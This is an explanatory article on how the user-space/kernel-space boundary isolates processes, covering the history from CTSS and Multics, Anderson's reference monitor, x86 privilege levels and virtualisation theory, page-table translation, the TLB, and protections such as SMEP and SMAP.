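# The boundary between user space and kernel space, and how well it isolates processes

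## What the boundary is meant to guarantee

The boundary between user space and kernel space separates ordinary programs from the kernel, the core of an operating system such as Linux, Windows or macOS. The kernel has full control of the hardware and controls what every other program may do. Those programs run as processes, each with its own address space (the set of memory addresses it can use) and a set of rights granted by the kernel. The processor maintains the boundary by running the kernel in kernel mode, where it carries out any instruction, and processes in user mode, where it blocks instructions that would give them control of the machine. User space is the memory that belongs to processes, and kernel space is the memory that belongs to the kernel.

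The boundary is needed because many programs share one processor and one memory, and any of them may be faulty or hostile. Course notes on kernels from Harvard start with about the simplest hostile program there is, a loop that never ends. A processor carries out instructions one after another, so once it entered such a loop, nothing else would ever run. The kernel could interpret each program's instructions itself and stop any program that ran too long, but this might be thousands of times slower than letting the processor execute them directly. A faster solution is a hardware timer that interrupts the running program at intervals, perhaps every millisecond, and returns control to the kernel. The kernel must be able to set this timer, but a process must not, because a process that could set it could also switch it off. Since the kernel and the process are both software, the processor needs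 a way to tell them apart, and the two modes provide it.

Engineers first faced the problem of isolating programs when they let several people use one computer at once. Around 1960 large machines ran jobs in batches, and removing a single bug usually took several hours or a whole day, according to *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962). MIT's answer was a supervisor program, an ancestor of the kernel, that ran each user's program in short bursts, ideally giving each one a turn about every fifth of a second. Programs that shared memory could overwrite each other or the supervisor, and one user's input operation could read data into another user's program. So the designers wanted hardware that protected memory, trapped every input-output instruction in a user's program and interrupted the program when its turn was over. MIT's IBM 7090 needed special modifications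 to do this. The supervisor took the lower 5,000 words of memory and left 27,000 to users, and the first version kept only one user's program in memory at a time, partly to protect users from one another.

Corbató wrote in *System Requirements for Multiple-Access, Time-shared Computers* that no existing computer was well designed for time-sharing. Other groups also altered their machines. *A User Machine in a Time-Sharing System* describes an SDS 930 computer to which engineers added a monitor mode and a user mode. In user mode, the hardware blocked a class of instructions and passed control to a system routine instead, which is broadly how processors still work.

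### The isolation argument

The guarantee that these mechanisms should deliver together takes the form of an argument with five premises.

1. In user mode, the processor refuses every instruction that could enlarge the process's powers.
2. Every memory access by a process goes through page tables, which translate its addresses and record what it may read, write or execute, and only the kernel can change them.
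3. A process enters kernel mode only at entry points that the kernel chose.
4. The kernel code behind those entry points grants callers only what they are entitled to.
5. The hardware behaves as its manual specifies.

The boundary is meant to guarantee that an unprivileged process, one that runs in user mode without administrator rights, can affect the kernel and other processes only in ways the kernel permits.

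One process can affect another by spying on it as well as by damaging it, so the guarantee has to cover both. Bos (2019) writes in *Operating Systems & Virtualisation Security* that, ideally, other processes cannot access a process's memory, learn anything about its activity that it does not choose to reveal, or indefinitely deny it its share of resources such as processor time.

The premises depend on one another. On x86-64, the processor design in most desktop computers and servers, a special register holds the location of the current page table, so page tables protect nothing unless the processor also prevents processes from changing that register. The tables are stored in memory, so they must also keep processes from accessing the pages that hold them. Fixed entry points matter because a process that could jump to any kernel address might bypass a permission check by landing just past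 it.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a design that an engineer can check against a processor manual and a fairly small part of the kernel's code. Premises 4 and 5 hold only if very large pieces of engineering contain no mistake that matters.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the isolation to hold, whether or not it deserves trust. In Linux and Windows it includes the whole kernel, because nearly all of the operating system runs as one domain with no internal isolation. As Bos points out, the code that looks up a process's identification number has the privileges to rewrite page tables, create root accounts and modify any file on the disk. Device drivers, which are often written by outside companies and are buggier than the core, also run in the kernel. Bos cites studies in which even good programmers introduced between 1 and 6 bugs per 1,000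 lines. At that rate a kernel of a million lines would contain 1,000 to 6,000 bugs. Many would not affect isolation, but a single bug that does is enough to break it if a process can cause the faulty code to run.

### Accidents and attackers

The boundary is good at containing crashes. When a process attempts an illegal operation, the processor raises a fault, which stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel. The kernel usually ends the process while everything else carries on. But a system that survives buggy programs is not necessarily secure, as Anderson (1972) argues in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. James P. Anderson was a consultant reporting for a panel of experts on behalf of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The main worry was deliberate penetration. Security professionals said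 informally that accidental disclosure happened less often on shared computers than in the handling of paper documents, but virtually no system of the day offered any protection against deliberate penetration. Anderson (1972) explains in the first volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, that the designers had assumed a benign environment, so the existing controls were "there to contain accidents or errors".

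An attacker who searches for a flaw can be far more likely to find it than a buggy program is to hit it by chance. *Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (Saltzer, 1975), an informal working paper that circulated at MIT, describes a large processor in which a modification made after delivery had accidentally disabled part of the circuitry that checked read and write permission. The check failed only for a rare kind of instruction that executes another instruction stored elsewhere, and only for certain addresses. Nobody noticed until a penetration team began a systematic study of the machine.

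Long service without incident is therefore weak evidence of security, and failed attacks are not much better. Anderson, who knew of no team that had tried and failed to break into a system, argued that a break-in proves a flaw exists, but a failed attempt leaves the state of the system unknown.

### Root and kernel mode

On Unix-like systems such as Linux, a process run by root, the administrator account, still runs in user mode, though people often equate root access with control of the kernel. The processor blocks the same instructions for a root process as for any other, and its memory accesses go through page tables. The difference lies in premise 4, which concerns what the caller is entitled to. The kernel ordinarily grants root requests that it denies to everyone else, including requests to load new code, such as a driver, into the kernel itself. A root process can therefore get code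 of its choice running in kernel mode with the kernel's permission, even when every mechanism of the boundary is working correctly.

Microsoft publishes criteria, last revised in May 2026, for deciding which reported Windows flaws it intends to fix with a security update. A flaw qualifies if it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and its classic example is the separation between kernel mode and user mode. Microsoft's goal for that boundary is to keep processes that run in user mode without administrator rights from accessing or altering the kernel's code and data. This goal doesn't cover administrators, and Microsoft separately lists the step from administrator to kernel as a non-boundary. Administrators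 can disable security features and uninstall security updates, so Microsoft counts them and their processes as part of the trusted computing base.

Under this policy, the same programming error can be a security hole or an ordinary bug, depending on who can trigger it. In its severity guidance, Microsoft treats exploitable memory corruption as a security matter when users who are not administrators can reach the faulty code. Administrator scenarios have no security concerns "by definition" and remain reliability issues. It is not always clear whether an attack requires administrator rights. Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report whose demonstration needed them. Engineers found no way to carry out the attack without those rights, but they could not confidently rule one out, so they fixed the code.

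According to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*, researchers at the security company SafeBreach argue that Microsoft's narrow definition of the boundary leaves Windows open to custom rootkits, malicious software that hides in the kernel and can neutralise security controls. They have a practical point, since an intruder in the kernel can blind monitoring tools that might still catch one who has only an administrator account. But Microsoft's reasoning still holds, because a promise to keep administrators out of the kernel means little while they are allowed to remove whatever enforces it.

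Keeping administrators out requires a part of the system that they do not control. Since October 2024 the Microsoft criteria have also covered the Secure Kernel, a second kernel in a more trusted layer whose private memory the ordinary Windows kernel cannot reach. The exemption for administrators applies only to the ordinary kernel. The criteria also distinguish boundaries from measures that make attacks harder or less likely, such as placing the kernel at unpredictable addresses, or User Account Control, which prompts for an administrator's consent before system-wide changes. Microsoft does not by default issue updates to fix bypasses of these measures, because it considers that a bypass alone poses no direct risk. The attacker would also need a flaw in a real boundary or another technique, such as deceiving the user.

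### The boundary and the access rules behind it

The processor enforces modes and memory permissions, but it does not represent files, users or passwords. When a process asks to open a file, kernel software decides whether to allow it. Kernels can apply quite different rules using the same hardware boundary. Under discretionary access control, someone with access to a file has some say over who else gets it, while under mandatory access control, a system-wide policy overrides individual users. The Bell–LaPadula model, created for the US government, is an example of mandatory access control. Users may read documents only at or below their own clearance and write documents only at or above it, so that secrets cannot flow to lower levels.

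Secrets can therefore leak even when the boundary holds. Saltzer describes an incident on CTSS, MIT's early time-sharing system. The administrator was editing the master list of users, which included their passwords, while an operator working in the same directory used the same editor to change the message of the day, which every user saw on logging in. The editor kept its working copy in an unprotected file, and both sessions used the same file. The complete password list appeared at the end of the message of the day, although no process had entered the supervisor improperly or touched another's memory.

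The isolation argument concludes that a process can do only what the kernel permits, and all of this is permitted. The kernel's rules may allow far too much. The same applies to an AI agent, a language model that acts by running programs and commands, when it runs as an ordinary process in someone's account.

### A standard for judging a kernel

Anderson's panel had a name for the mechanism it wanted, the reference monitor: something that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. He set three requirements for any real mechanism of this kind:

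- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can cancel its decisions.
- It must always be invoked. If the checks do not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness people can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

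Microsoft has to count administrators in the trusted computing base because of the rule about exempt programs. A process that is allowed to turn off the checks is in effect exempt from them.

Anderson applied the standard to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not meet the standard as a reference monitor either. With its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several successful penetration exercises had already shown that it could not protect itself. Anderson thought similar criticism applied to every other commercial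 system.

Anderson attributed the problem to hardware that offered all-or-nothing protection. He explained that the supervisor needed to reach users' memory to serve them, so designers gave the whole supervisor unrestricted access, and every part of it then had to be correct.

Modern operating systems still face this dilemma. Page tables control access at a much finer grain than Honeywell's bounds did, and they apply to every access that a process makes. But Windows, Linux and macOS still keep most of the operating system in a single privileged domain, as Bos notes, and little isolates the components inside that domain from one another. Anderson's criticism of GCOS III can be made of them too, that either the checking stops at the kernel's edge, or the whole kernel does the checking and is too big for anyone to verify. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into a small "security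 kernel", either at the heart of one operating system or underneath several, each in its own virtual machine. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code matches its specification, can rule out a wide range of common flaws where developers manage it, though Bos treats a fully verified system as the extreme case.

All three requirements concern the mechanism's design and code, and they depend on premise 5. The panel's model assumed that the hardware either worked properly or tolerated its own faults. Anderson wrote that experience with large shared systems showed hardware problems generally had little effect on security, "except for a few isolated incidents".

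## Privilege levels: what the processor refuses in user mode

An x86 processor determines whether to refuse an instruction by checking its current privilege level, a number from 0 to 3 stored in the lowest two bits of the CS register. Level 0 is kernel mode and level 3 is user mode, so a lower number means more privilege. CS once had many more uses, but according to Harvard's *Kernel 2*, x86-64 now uses it for almost nothing except the privilege level.

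A process can read its privilege level from CS, but it cannot simply write a 0 there. *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine* (Robin and Irvine, 2000) examines each of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions. Ordinary register-loading instructions do not work on CS. Some jumps and calls do change it, but the processor compares privilege levels first. Code at level 0 may drop to level 3, and the kernel does this whenever it starts or resumes a process. Trying to go from 3 to 0 causes a fault unless the process uses an entry point that the kernel has set up.

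An instruction is privileged if it works at level 0 and causes a fault in user mode. A few examples show what a process could do if the processor carried them out:

| Operation | x86 instruction | What a process could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Load a new page table | MOV to CR3 | Give itself access to any memory in the machine |
| Mask (block) interrupts | CLI | Keep the processor for as long as it liked |
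| Halt the processor | HLT | Stop all work until the next interrupt |
| Exchange data with devices | IN, OUT | Read a disk directly, whatever the file permissions |
| Replace the interrupt table | LIDT | Choose the code that runs in kernel mode at the next fault |

CLI, IN and OUT are a special case because the kernel can adjust the level they require. That level is stored in a two-bit field in the processor's flags register, which only code at level 0 can change. A kernel could therefore let a chosen process mask interrupts or reach devices, so for these instructions premise 1 depends on the kernel's settings as well as on the processor's design. Kernels also control many devices by reading and writing particular memory addresses, and the page tables keep processes from accessing those addresses.

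Other processors have similar privilege levels under different names. Arm numbers its levels in the opposite direction, so programs run at exception level 0 (EL0) and the kernel usually runs at EL1. EL2 is for a hypervisor, which is software that runs several kernels on one machine, and EL3 is for firmware, the software that comes with the hardware. RISC-V, an open processor design, has user mode (U) for programs, supervisor mode (S) for the kernel and machine mode (M) for firmware.

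### A refused instruction, step by step

Suppose a process on an x86 machine running Linux tries to halt the processor with the HLT instruction. The kernel uses HLT to save power when no program has work to do.

1. The processor finds a 3 in the low bits of CS and does not carry out the instruction. It raises a general protection fault, as it does for other privileged instructions outside level 0.
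2. It looks up this kind of fault in the interrupt table, which the kernel filled in while the machine was starting. The table and some related structures supply the address of the kernel code to run, the stack (working memory) for that code and the new privilege level.
3. It saves the process's CS, stack pointer and instruction pointer on the kernel's stack and loads the new values. The level is now 0 and the kernel is running.
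4. The kernel sees from the saved CS that the fault came from user mode. It sends the process a signal called SIGSEGV, which is also what a process gets for touching forbidden memory. Unless the program has arranged to handle the signal, the kernel ends the process and runs another.

The process has caused a switch to kernel mode, but it doesn't control what happens at level 0 because it chose none of the values that the processor loaded in step 3. If the program handles the signal, its handler still runs at level 3, and returning to the HLT instruction causes the same fault again.

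### A process that never asks for anything

A process that loops forever causes no fault, because each of its instructions is harmless. The kernel depends on the timer interrupt to get the processor back. When the interrupt arrives, the processor stops between two instructions. As it did for HLT, it then looks up the entry in the interrupt table, saves part of the process's state and runs the kernel's code at level 0. The kernel saves the remaining registers. If the process has used up its turn, the kernel loads another process's registers and page table and returns to level 3. When the looping process gets its next turn, it continues from where it stopped.

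A timer prevents starvation but does not guarantee a fair share of the processor. In an example from Harvard, a program called Eve loops forever while a program called Alice gives up the processor voluntarily each time it runs. With a timer, Eve still gets more time than Alice, but Alice no longer starves. Formally, a process starves if it demands a resource infinitely many times and gets it only finitely many times, so a process that waited an hour for every turn would not be starving.

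The timer is useless if a process can mask interrupts. The processor refuses CLI with a fault, but POPF loads several flags at once. Some record the results of arithmetic, and ordinary programs have good reason to restore them. Another controls whether the processor responds to interrupts. When a process without the required privilege uses POPF, the processor leaves the interrupt flag unchanged and raises no fault, as Robin and Irvine describe, so the loop remains interruptible. Ignoring the request satisfies premise 1 as well as a fault would, but the difference matters a great deal for virtual machines.

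### From eight rings to two levels

The time-sharing system Multics had eight privilege levels, called rings and numbered from 0 to 7. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes a processor that enforced them. Whatever a process could do in one ring, it could also do in every ring with a lower number, and privileged instructions worked only in ring 0. Each segment, a separately protected block of memory, carried numbers that told the processor which rings could read, write or execute it.

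Multics used the rings as follows:

- Ring 0 held the core of the supervisor, which controlled access, input and output, and the sharing of memory and processors.
- Ring 1 held the rest of the supervisor, such as accounting.
- Rings 2 and 3 were for protected subsystems that users built themselves, for instance a program that gave access to a sensitive database and logged every request.
- Ring 4 was for ordinary programs.
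- Ring 5 was for untested programs or ones borrowed from somebody else.
- Rings 6 and 7 had no direct access to the supervisor. A student's program might run in ring 6 while a grading program in ring 4 evaluated it.

Splitting the supervisor limited the damage from errors. Engineers could change something in ring 1 without recertifying ring 0. Bos criticizes modern kernels for lacking this kind of internal division.

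Multics made little use of its rings at first. The original Honeywell 645 had no hardware support for them, so supervisor software handled each change of ring. Multics began with two supervisor rings and one user ring, and for a while it ran the whole supervisor in one ring while the developers tuned the software for crossing between rings. Because crossings were slow, the developers also put more code in the inner rings. In the package that handled typewriter terminals, only two functions needed protection, copying data in and out of shared buffers and starting the input or output, but they were so closely tied to the rest that the developers put the entire package in the lowest-numbered ring. Schroeder and Saltzer expected that faster crossings in hardware would change such decisions.

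The x86 processor has four privilege levels, called rings and numbered 0 to 3, but mainstream systems use only 0 and 3. One reason is portability, since early versions of Windows NT also ran on processors with only two levels and its designers could not rely on more. Another is that x86 page tables mark each page as either user or supervisor, and the processor treats levels 0, 1 and 2 all as supervisor. A driver at level 1 could not execute privileged instructions, but the page tables would not stop it from overwriting the kernel's memory.

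Rings are also poorly suited to separating components that should have equal privilege. A network driver and a disk driver should not have access to each other's memory, and neither should have more privilege than the other, but rings can only rank them. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that their scheme did not provide for "mutually suspicious programs" within one process. More rings also add little protection if the system trusts the code in all of them. VMS, an operating system for the VAX computer, used four, but according to Robin and Irvine the inner three all contained fully trusted operating system software. Intel later proposed X86S, a simplified x86 design without levels 1 and 2, but cancelled it.

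### Sensitive instructions that get through

Checking premise 1 means examining every instruction a processor has. Work on virtual machines provided a precise way to do this. A hypervisor can run a whole kernel in user mode as if it were an ordinary program. When this guest kernel tries a privileged instruction, the processor faults, and the hypervisor takes over and simulates the result. The method fails if an instruction that should fault runs without doing so.

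The Popek and Goldberg theorem of 1974 gives a condition under which the method works. It describes the state of a simplified machine as (E, M, P, R), where E is the contents of memory, M is the mode, P is the position in the program, and R is a register that sets where the program's memory starts and how large it is. It then sorts instructions in two ways:

- An instruction is privileged if it traps (passes control to the supervisor) in user mode but not in supervisor mode, when E, P and R are the same. An instruction that the processor silently ignores in user mode does not count.
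- An instruction is sensitive if it can change M or R without trapping on a memory error, or if its effect depends on M or on where in real memory the program is.

If every sensitive instruction is also privileged, a hypervisor can be built for the machine. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a hypervisor can sometimes work around a sensitive instruction that isn't privileged.

The Pentium failed this kind of test. Robin and Irvine counted 17 instructions that were sensitive but not privileged. One is POPF. If a guest kernel running in user mode uses POPF to mask interrupts, the processor ignores the change without faulting, so the hypervisor gets no chance to simulate it. Another is the instruction that copies CS into memory. A guest kernel that uses it to check its privilege level gets a value other than 0, and may stop.

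But a processor can fail this test and still satisfy premise 1. A hypervisor has to make the guest kernel behave as it would on a real machine, whereas premise 1 only requires that a process gain no power. The PDP-10, a computer of that period, had an instruction that returned the processor to user mode without trapping. This was enough to rule out an ordinary hypervisor, but a process already in user mode could gain nothing from it. The Pentium's 17 instructions are similar. As Robin and Irvine describe them, none lets a process raise its level except through an entry point set up by the kernel, and none lets it load a protected register. Premise 1 therefore holds, at least for the documented instructions, which were the ones they examined.

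Some of the 17 instructions did reveal information, however. SGDT and SIDT report the addresses of the global descriptor table, which describes memory segments, and the interrupt table, both in kernel memory. Only level 0 could change where the processor looked for these tables, but any process could read their addresses. That undermines the practice of placing the kernel at unpredictable addresses. An attacker with a flaw that can alter kernel memory still needs to know which addresses to target, and these instructions provided part of that information.

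Intel's remedy was User-Mode Instruction Prevention (UMIP). When a kernel enables it, SGDT, SIDT and three similar instructions (SLDT, SMSW and STR) cause a general protection fault outside level 0. In *x86 User-Mode Instruction Prevention and winehq*, Intel's Neri (2016) told the developers of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, that UMIP was coming in new processors. Some of those Windows programs used the affected instructions, as did programs running under DOSEMU2, which does the same job for DOS software. If Linux had treated the new fault like an attempted HLT, it would have terminated programs that had worked for years.

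Linux instead catches the fault and returns dummy results. *x86/traps* (Neri, 2017) describes the change that introduced this in Linux 4.15 for SGDT, SIDT and SMSW, though not for 64-bit programs. In Linux 6.1, the code covers all five instructions, and 64-bit programs as well (Neri, 2017, *umip.c*). For the two table addresses, it returns fixed numbers near the top of kernel memory. This is enough for Wine, which relies on the address being in kernel memory but does not need the real one. The kernel then moves the process on to its next instruction.

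UMIP covers only five of the 17, and it protects information rather than making virtual machines possible. Intel and AMD added separate extensions, VT-x and AMD-V, to support virtual machines. The lecture slides *Virtualisation theory* describe both as explicit attempts to meet the 1974 criteria. With these extensions a guest kernel runs at level 0, so CS shows the level the kernel was written for. But this level 0 is restricted, because the processor can pass control to the hypervisor when the guest attempts certain operations.

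### The levels beneath the kernel

A kernel in a virtual machine can therefore run at level 0 without controlling the hardware. It manages its own processes and page tables as usual, while the hypervisor decides how much real memory it gets and which devices it can reach. Engineers sometimes call the hypervisor's level "ring −1" because x86 had already assigned 0 to the kernel's level.

Firmware can have more privilege than the kernel even on a machine with no hypervisor. x86 processors have a System Management Mode, nicknamed "ring −2". An interrupt that the kernel cannot mask suspends whatever is running and starts firmware code in memory that the firmware can make inaccessible to the kernel. EL3 on Arm and machine mode on RISC-V also give firmware more privilege than the kernel. "Ring −3" refers to Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor. These are separate small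 processors that run their own software, so the kernel's privilege level on the main processor gives it no authority over them.

The kernel has full control over processes, but other software can have more privilege than the kernel. A hypervisor or firmware with access to all of memory can read or change any process, however carefully the kernel checks its callers. The trusted computing base for the isolation argument therefore includes this software as well as the kernel and the processor. Premise 5 has to cover it too, because it is part of the machine the kernel runs on.

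A more privileged level can also protect things from the kernel. Microsoft's Secure Kernel relies on a hypervisor to isolate it. Similarly, an intruder who takes over the kernel of a rented virtual machine controls every process inside it, but needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach other customers' machines on the same computer.

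## Separate address spaces: how page tables keep processes apart

Privilege levels alone cannot protect memory, because every program constantly reads and writes it with unprivileged instructions. The instruction that stores a letter in a text editor's document could overwrite another program's data if given a different address, so the processor has to check the address every time. Versions of Mac OS before Mac OS X did not isolate programs' memory from one another, and according to Harvard's notes, a memory bug in one process could crash the whole machine.

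The addresses in a program are virtual, and the processor uses a page table to translate each one into a physical address, which identifies a location in the memory chips. Since each process has its own page table, the same virtual address can refer to different physical locations in different processes. A process cannot reach another's memory by guessing where it is, because its own page table determines where every address it uses leads. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*, the first computer with paged virtual memory was the Ferranti Atlas of 1962. Intel brought it to x86 in 1985 with the 80386.

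### Translating an address

An x86-64 address has 64 bits, but the usual four-level page tables translate only the lowest 48. The other 16 must all be copies of the highest translated bit. Valid addresses therefore form two blocks of 128 terabytes, one at the bottom of the range and one at the top. Linux and Windows give the bottom block to the process and keep the top one for the kernel.

The processor translates addresses in units of memory called pages, which usually contain 4,096 bytes (4 KB). The lowest 12 bits of an address are the offset, which gives a byte's position within its page, since 2<sup>12</sup> is 4,096. The remaining 36 bits identify the page. A single table with one 8-byte entry for every possible page would take up 512 GB per process, and nearly all of its entries would describe memory the process never uses.

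x86-64 uses a tree of small tables instead. As TU Graz's course notes explain, each table is 4 KB long and has 512 entries, so 9 bits are enough to select one. Four levels of tables use 36 bits, and the offset uses the other 12.

Take the address 0x401234, where 0x marks a hexadecimal number. In binary, split into groups of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 12 bits, it is:

`000000000 000000000 000000010 000000001 001000110100`

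| Address bits | What they select | Value in 0x401234 | Memory covered by one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47–39 | Entry in the first table | 0 | 512 GB |
| 38–30 | Entry in the second table | 0 | 1 GB |
| 29–21 | Entry in the third table | 2 | 2 MB |
| 20–12 | Entry in the fourth table | 1 | 4 KB |
| 11–0 | Byte within the page | 0x234 (564) | – |

The numbers add up to the original address: two blocks of 2 MB, one page of 4 KB and 564 bytes.

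Suppose a text editor and a mail program both read from 0x401234. The physical addresses below are invented, but the steps are the ones that Intel's manual describes. For the editor, they are as follows:

1. The processor takes the physical address of the editor's first table from the CR3 register. It reads entry 0, which contains the physical address of a second table.
2. It reads entry 0 of the second table and finds the address of a third.
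3. It reads entry 2 of the third table and finds the address of a fourth.
4. It reads entry 1 of the fourth table, which contains the address of a physical page, say 0x7C0000.
5. It adds the offset, 0x234, and reads from physical address 0x7C0234.

When the mail program runs, CR3 points to a different first table. The processor uses the same indices, 0, 0, 2 and 1, but finds different entries. The last entry might give the physical page 0x93F000, so the mail program reads from 0x93F234. The page tables hide these physical addresses from both programs.

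The tree saves space because an empty entry near the top marks a whole region as unmapped, so the kernel needs no tables below it. A very small process could need only four tables, or 16 KB. The processor can also stop its lookup early, because an entry in the third table can point directly to a 2 MB page, and an entry in the second to a 1 GB page. Some newer processors add a fifth level, which extends addresses to 57 bits. Linux's memory code always assumes five levels and skips any that the hardware doesn't use.

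Premise 2 also requires that only the kernel can change the tables. A process cannot load CR3, and it cannot reach the pages that hold the tables because paging hides them from it, as Santilli notes in *x86 paging*. A process can request more memory or read-only protection for a page, but the kernel chooses the physical pages and writes the table entries. The kernel must also erase a page before giving it to a new owner, since changing a table entry does not remove the previous owner's data.

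### Permission bits and page faults

Each table entry contains some permission bits as well as an address. Four of them matter most for isolation:

| Bit | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present | If 0, the processor does not use the entry, and any access through it causes a fault |
| 1 | Read/write | If 0, a process cannot write to the memory |
| 2 | User/supervisor | If 0, code in user mode cannot access the memory at all |
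| 63 | Execute-disable | If 1, the processor refuses to run instructions from the memory |

Page-table entries have no separate bit for reading, so a process can normally read any page that is present and open to user mode. The execute-disable bit, also called no-execute, works only if the kernel has enabled it. It helps when an attacker puts instructions in a program's input and then diverts the program into running them. If the kernel has marked the program's data as non-executable, the diversion causes a fault.

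The same permission bits appear at every level of the tree, and the strictest setting applies. A process can write to a page only if all four entries leading to it allow writing. According to Intel's description of the user/supervisor bit, one entry in the first table can therefore block user-mode access to 512 GB, regardless of the settings further down. The entries are stored in memory, so this protection also depends on the memory chips, where Rowhammer attacks can flip bits.

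When an access breaks these rules, the processor raises a page fault. It records the address, whether the access was a write, and whether it came from user mode, then passes control to the kernel. Correct programs cause page faults too. The kernel may have allocated memory to the process without yet choosing a physical page for it, or it may have moved a page to disk to free up memory. In these cases the kernel fills in the entry and lets the process retry the instruction. If the process had no right to make the access, the kernel sends it the SIGSEGV signal described earlier.

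The kernel cannot determine from the present bit alone which of these has happened, so it keeps its own record of the address ranges each process may use and checks it when a fault occurs. A mistake there could lead the kernel to create an entry the process should not have, and the processor would then enforce the wrong permissions. Whether the kernel fills in the tables correctly falls under premise 4, since premise 2 concerns only who controls them.

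### Cached translations

Four table lookups for every memory access would make programs very slow. The processor avoids most of them by keeping recent translations, with their permissions, in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If the editor reads from 0x401234 and then from 0x401238, the second read can use the cached translation, because both addresses are on the same page.

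If the processor still used the editor's cached translation for 0x401234 after the kernel switched to the mail program, the mail program would read the editor's memory. When the kernel loads the mail program's table address into CR3, a simple x86 processor therefore discards all cached translations except those the kernel has marked as valid in every process. Newer processors can label each translation with a number for its address space, so translations for several processes can stay in the cache and the processor uses only those with the current label.

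The TLB can also be out of date within a single process. Suppose the kernel takes a page from the editor to give to the mail program. Even after the kernel changes the editor's table entry, the processor may keep using the old translation and its permissions, so the kernel must make the processor discard them. If the editor has threads (parts that run at the same time) on several processor cores, the kernel must interrupt those cores too. It can safely give the page to another process only after every core has discarded the old translation. The "page tables" in premise 2 must therefore include these cached copies, which the hardware does not update automatically.

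### The kernel in every address space

The kernel needs page tables too, since its own code uses virtual addresses. It could have its own address space, but then every system call and interrupt would require switching page tables and might empty much of the TLB. To avoid this, Windows and Unix-like systems traditionally map the kernel into every process's address space, according to *kGuard* (2012), an article in the magazine ;login:. The kernel's pages are at the same addresses in every process, with the user/supervisor bit set to 0. When an interrupt arrives, the kernel's code is already mapped, and the change to level 0 makes it accessible.

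Harvard's notes illustrate this with a toy machine that has 27 addresses and two page tables. Its memory holds the words "chirp", "meow", "bark" and "blub" on separate pages. With the first table, user-mode code can reach "chirp" and "meow". With the second, it can reach "chirp" and "bark", and the page holding "bark" has the same virtual address that the page holding "meow" has in the first table. Kernel-mode code can also reach "blub" with either table, because both point to the same lower-level table of kernel pages. Real kernels share parts of the page-table tree in much the same way, so they do not have to copy all their tables for each process.

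When a process tries to read one of the kernel's addresses, the processor finds a valid translation, perhaps even in the TLB, but the user/supervisor bit is 0 and the current privilege level is 3. It therefore raises a page fault instead of completing the read. The kernel finds that the address lies outside the ranges it has granted the process and sends it SIGSEGV. According to the manual, the process never receives the value. The Meltdown flaw showed that this did not fully hold on some processors. Kernels on those machines now remove most of their pages from the page table while a process runs, which is called kernel page-table isolation.

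### When the kernel strays into user memory

The user/supervisor bit originally restricted only user mode. According to slides by Intel, the processor could run instructions only from user pages in user mode, but from either user or supervisor pages at privilege levels 0 to 2. The same rule applied to data, so the kernel could freely read and write a process's memory.

The kernel needs some of this access. To save a document for a process, for example, it has to read the document from the process's memory. The danger comes from access that the kernel's programmers never intended. Suppose a kernel bug lets an attacker change a pointer, a stored address that the kernel will use later. If the pointer should lead to a kernel function but now leads to a user page, the kernel will run whatever code the attacker has put there. That code runs at level 0, because the privilege level comes from the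 CS register and not from the page that contains the code.

In *ret2dir*, Kemerlis, Polychronakis and Keromytis (2014) call these return-to-user attacks. They save the attacker a lot of work. Placing the kernel at unpredictable addresses does not help much, because the attacker's code is in their own process, at an address they chose. Marking the kernel's data as non-executable does not help either, because the process decides which of its own pages are executable.

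Developers first tried to stop this in software. In August 2006 the PaX project, which produced security patches for Linux, released UDEREF, which was meant to prevent the kernel from accidentally accessing user memory, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *SMAP, SMEP and their friends*. With kGuard, the compiler instead added checks wherever a corrupted pointer could divert the kernel.

Intel then built the protection into its processors in two parts:

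- **Supervisor Mode Execution Prevention (SMEP)** makes the processor fault if the kernel tries to run instructions from a user page. It appeared in 2012 with the Ivy Bridge processors, and PaX Team (2012), in *Supervisor Mode Access Prevention*, described running code from user pages as the favourite technique of people attacking kernels.
- **Supervisor Mode Access Prevention (SMAP)** does the same for reading and writing data. Intel published its design in 2012, and Linux added support that December.

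SMEP can stay on all the time, because a kernel has no good reason to run a process's code at level 0. SMAP needs exceptions, because the kernel has to copy data to and from processes. Before each copy, the kernel runs an instruction called STAC, which sets a flag that permits the access. Afterwards it runs CLAC to clear the flag. The reference page *STAC* specifies that the instruction works only at level 0. A process can still set the flag with POPF, because the flag has an older use in user mode, so the kernel clears it on entry.

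SMAP also exposes ordinary mistakes. Linux kernel programmers are supposed to use special functions to access user memory, but they sometimes forgot, and nobody noticed because direct access worked anyway. With SMAP, direct access causes a fault.

Arm's equivalents are Privileged Execute Never (PXN), which stops the kernel from running code in user pages, and Privileged Access Never (PAN), which stops it from reading or writing those pages except through instructions meant for the purpose. On RISC-V, supervisor mode can never run code from user pages, and a kernel-controlled setting determines whether it can access their data.

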